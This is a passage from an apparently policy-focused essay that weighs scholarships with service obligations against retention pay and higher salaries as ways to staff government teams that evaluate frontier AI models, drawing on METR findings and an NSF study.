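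*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic also found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that speed, three years of a researcher's training would span about six years of progress at the earlier pace.

Evaluators may still have work to do. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A good doctorate teaches evaluators to decide what to test and whether a test measures what it should. But models may well improve at that by 2030, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep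 up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A contract that names today's methods could therefore commit someone to work that is no longer needed.

A funder can include the delay in its cost comparison. If it thinks a year of evaluation work in 2027 is worth twice as much as one in 2030, an added year from the scholarship at $197,000 is no better value than an added year now at $394,000. Retention pay of $50,000 a year costs less than $394,000 per added year as long as fewer than about 87% of the years it pays for would have been worked anyway. A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI within three years will discount later work even more, while one who expects mandatory audits and a long need for inspectors may ignore the delay.

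The lag also depends on whom the funder picks. It is a year or less if the funder pays for the last year of a doctorate, or for six months of retraining for an experienced security engineer. Both are more like giving money after hiring than like giving an undergraduate a scholarship.

### Public posts that pay below the market

A service obligation makes most sense for a government that needs its own evaluators. Someone who doesn't depend on the labs' fees or on AI safety donors has to test frontier models. Civil service pay cannot come close to what the labs offer, and a government that paid its testers $300,000 would soon face complaints about pay from the rest of its staff.

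Few people would take these jobs without an incentive, which is when the formula favours a scholarship. If only 20 of the 100 recipients would have served anyway, an added year costs $71,000 on top of the salary. Raising the pay of the same 67 posts from $90,000 to $300,000 instead would cost the government an extra $42.2 million over three years, or about $299,000 for each added year.

NSF's 2024 study of a separate AI scholarship supports part of this case. NSF found that federal demand for people with master's degrees and doctorates in AI was well above the number likely to enter government in 2028, and that most AI graduates went to the private sector. About half of federal AI openings were for new master's graduates, and a fifth were for new doctorates. Interviewees at 5 of 11 universities said such a scholarship would be an important incentive for their students to work for the government.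 However, the money would have gone to universities, and NSF made its forecasts before the 2025 cuts.

As in the earlier buyout example, the obligation would keep a recipient whose best offer is an ordinary security job, but not one with an offer from a frontier lab. An evaluation team needs both kinds of people, with a few researchers who can invent a test and more engineers who can build the environment, run it hundreds of times and read the logs. The obligation could help a government keep the engineers, but the government would need other ways to keep the researchers, such as access to unreleased models that no university has.

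The Digital Corps kept 87% of its graduates in government with no debt, which is an obvious objection to service obligations. But it recruits people who already have the skills, and a government short of trained evaluators may have to pay to train more. It could do that without requiring service, but legislators may be unwilling to pay for degrees that lead straight to a private company. If a scholarship with a service obligation is the only kind they will fund, it should be compared with no scholarship at all.

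Even then, the government should guarantee each recipient either a post or release from the debt, and let evaluators move to another agency if a minister or manager suppresses their findings.
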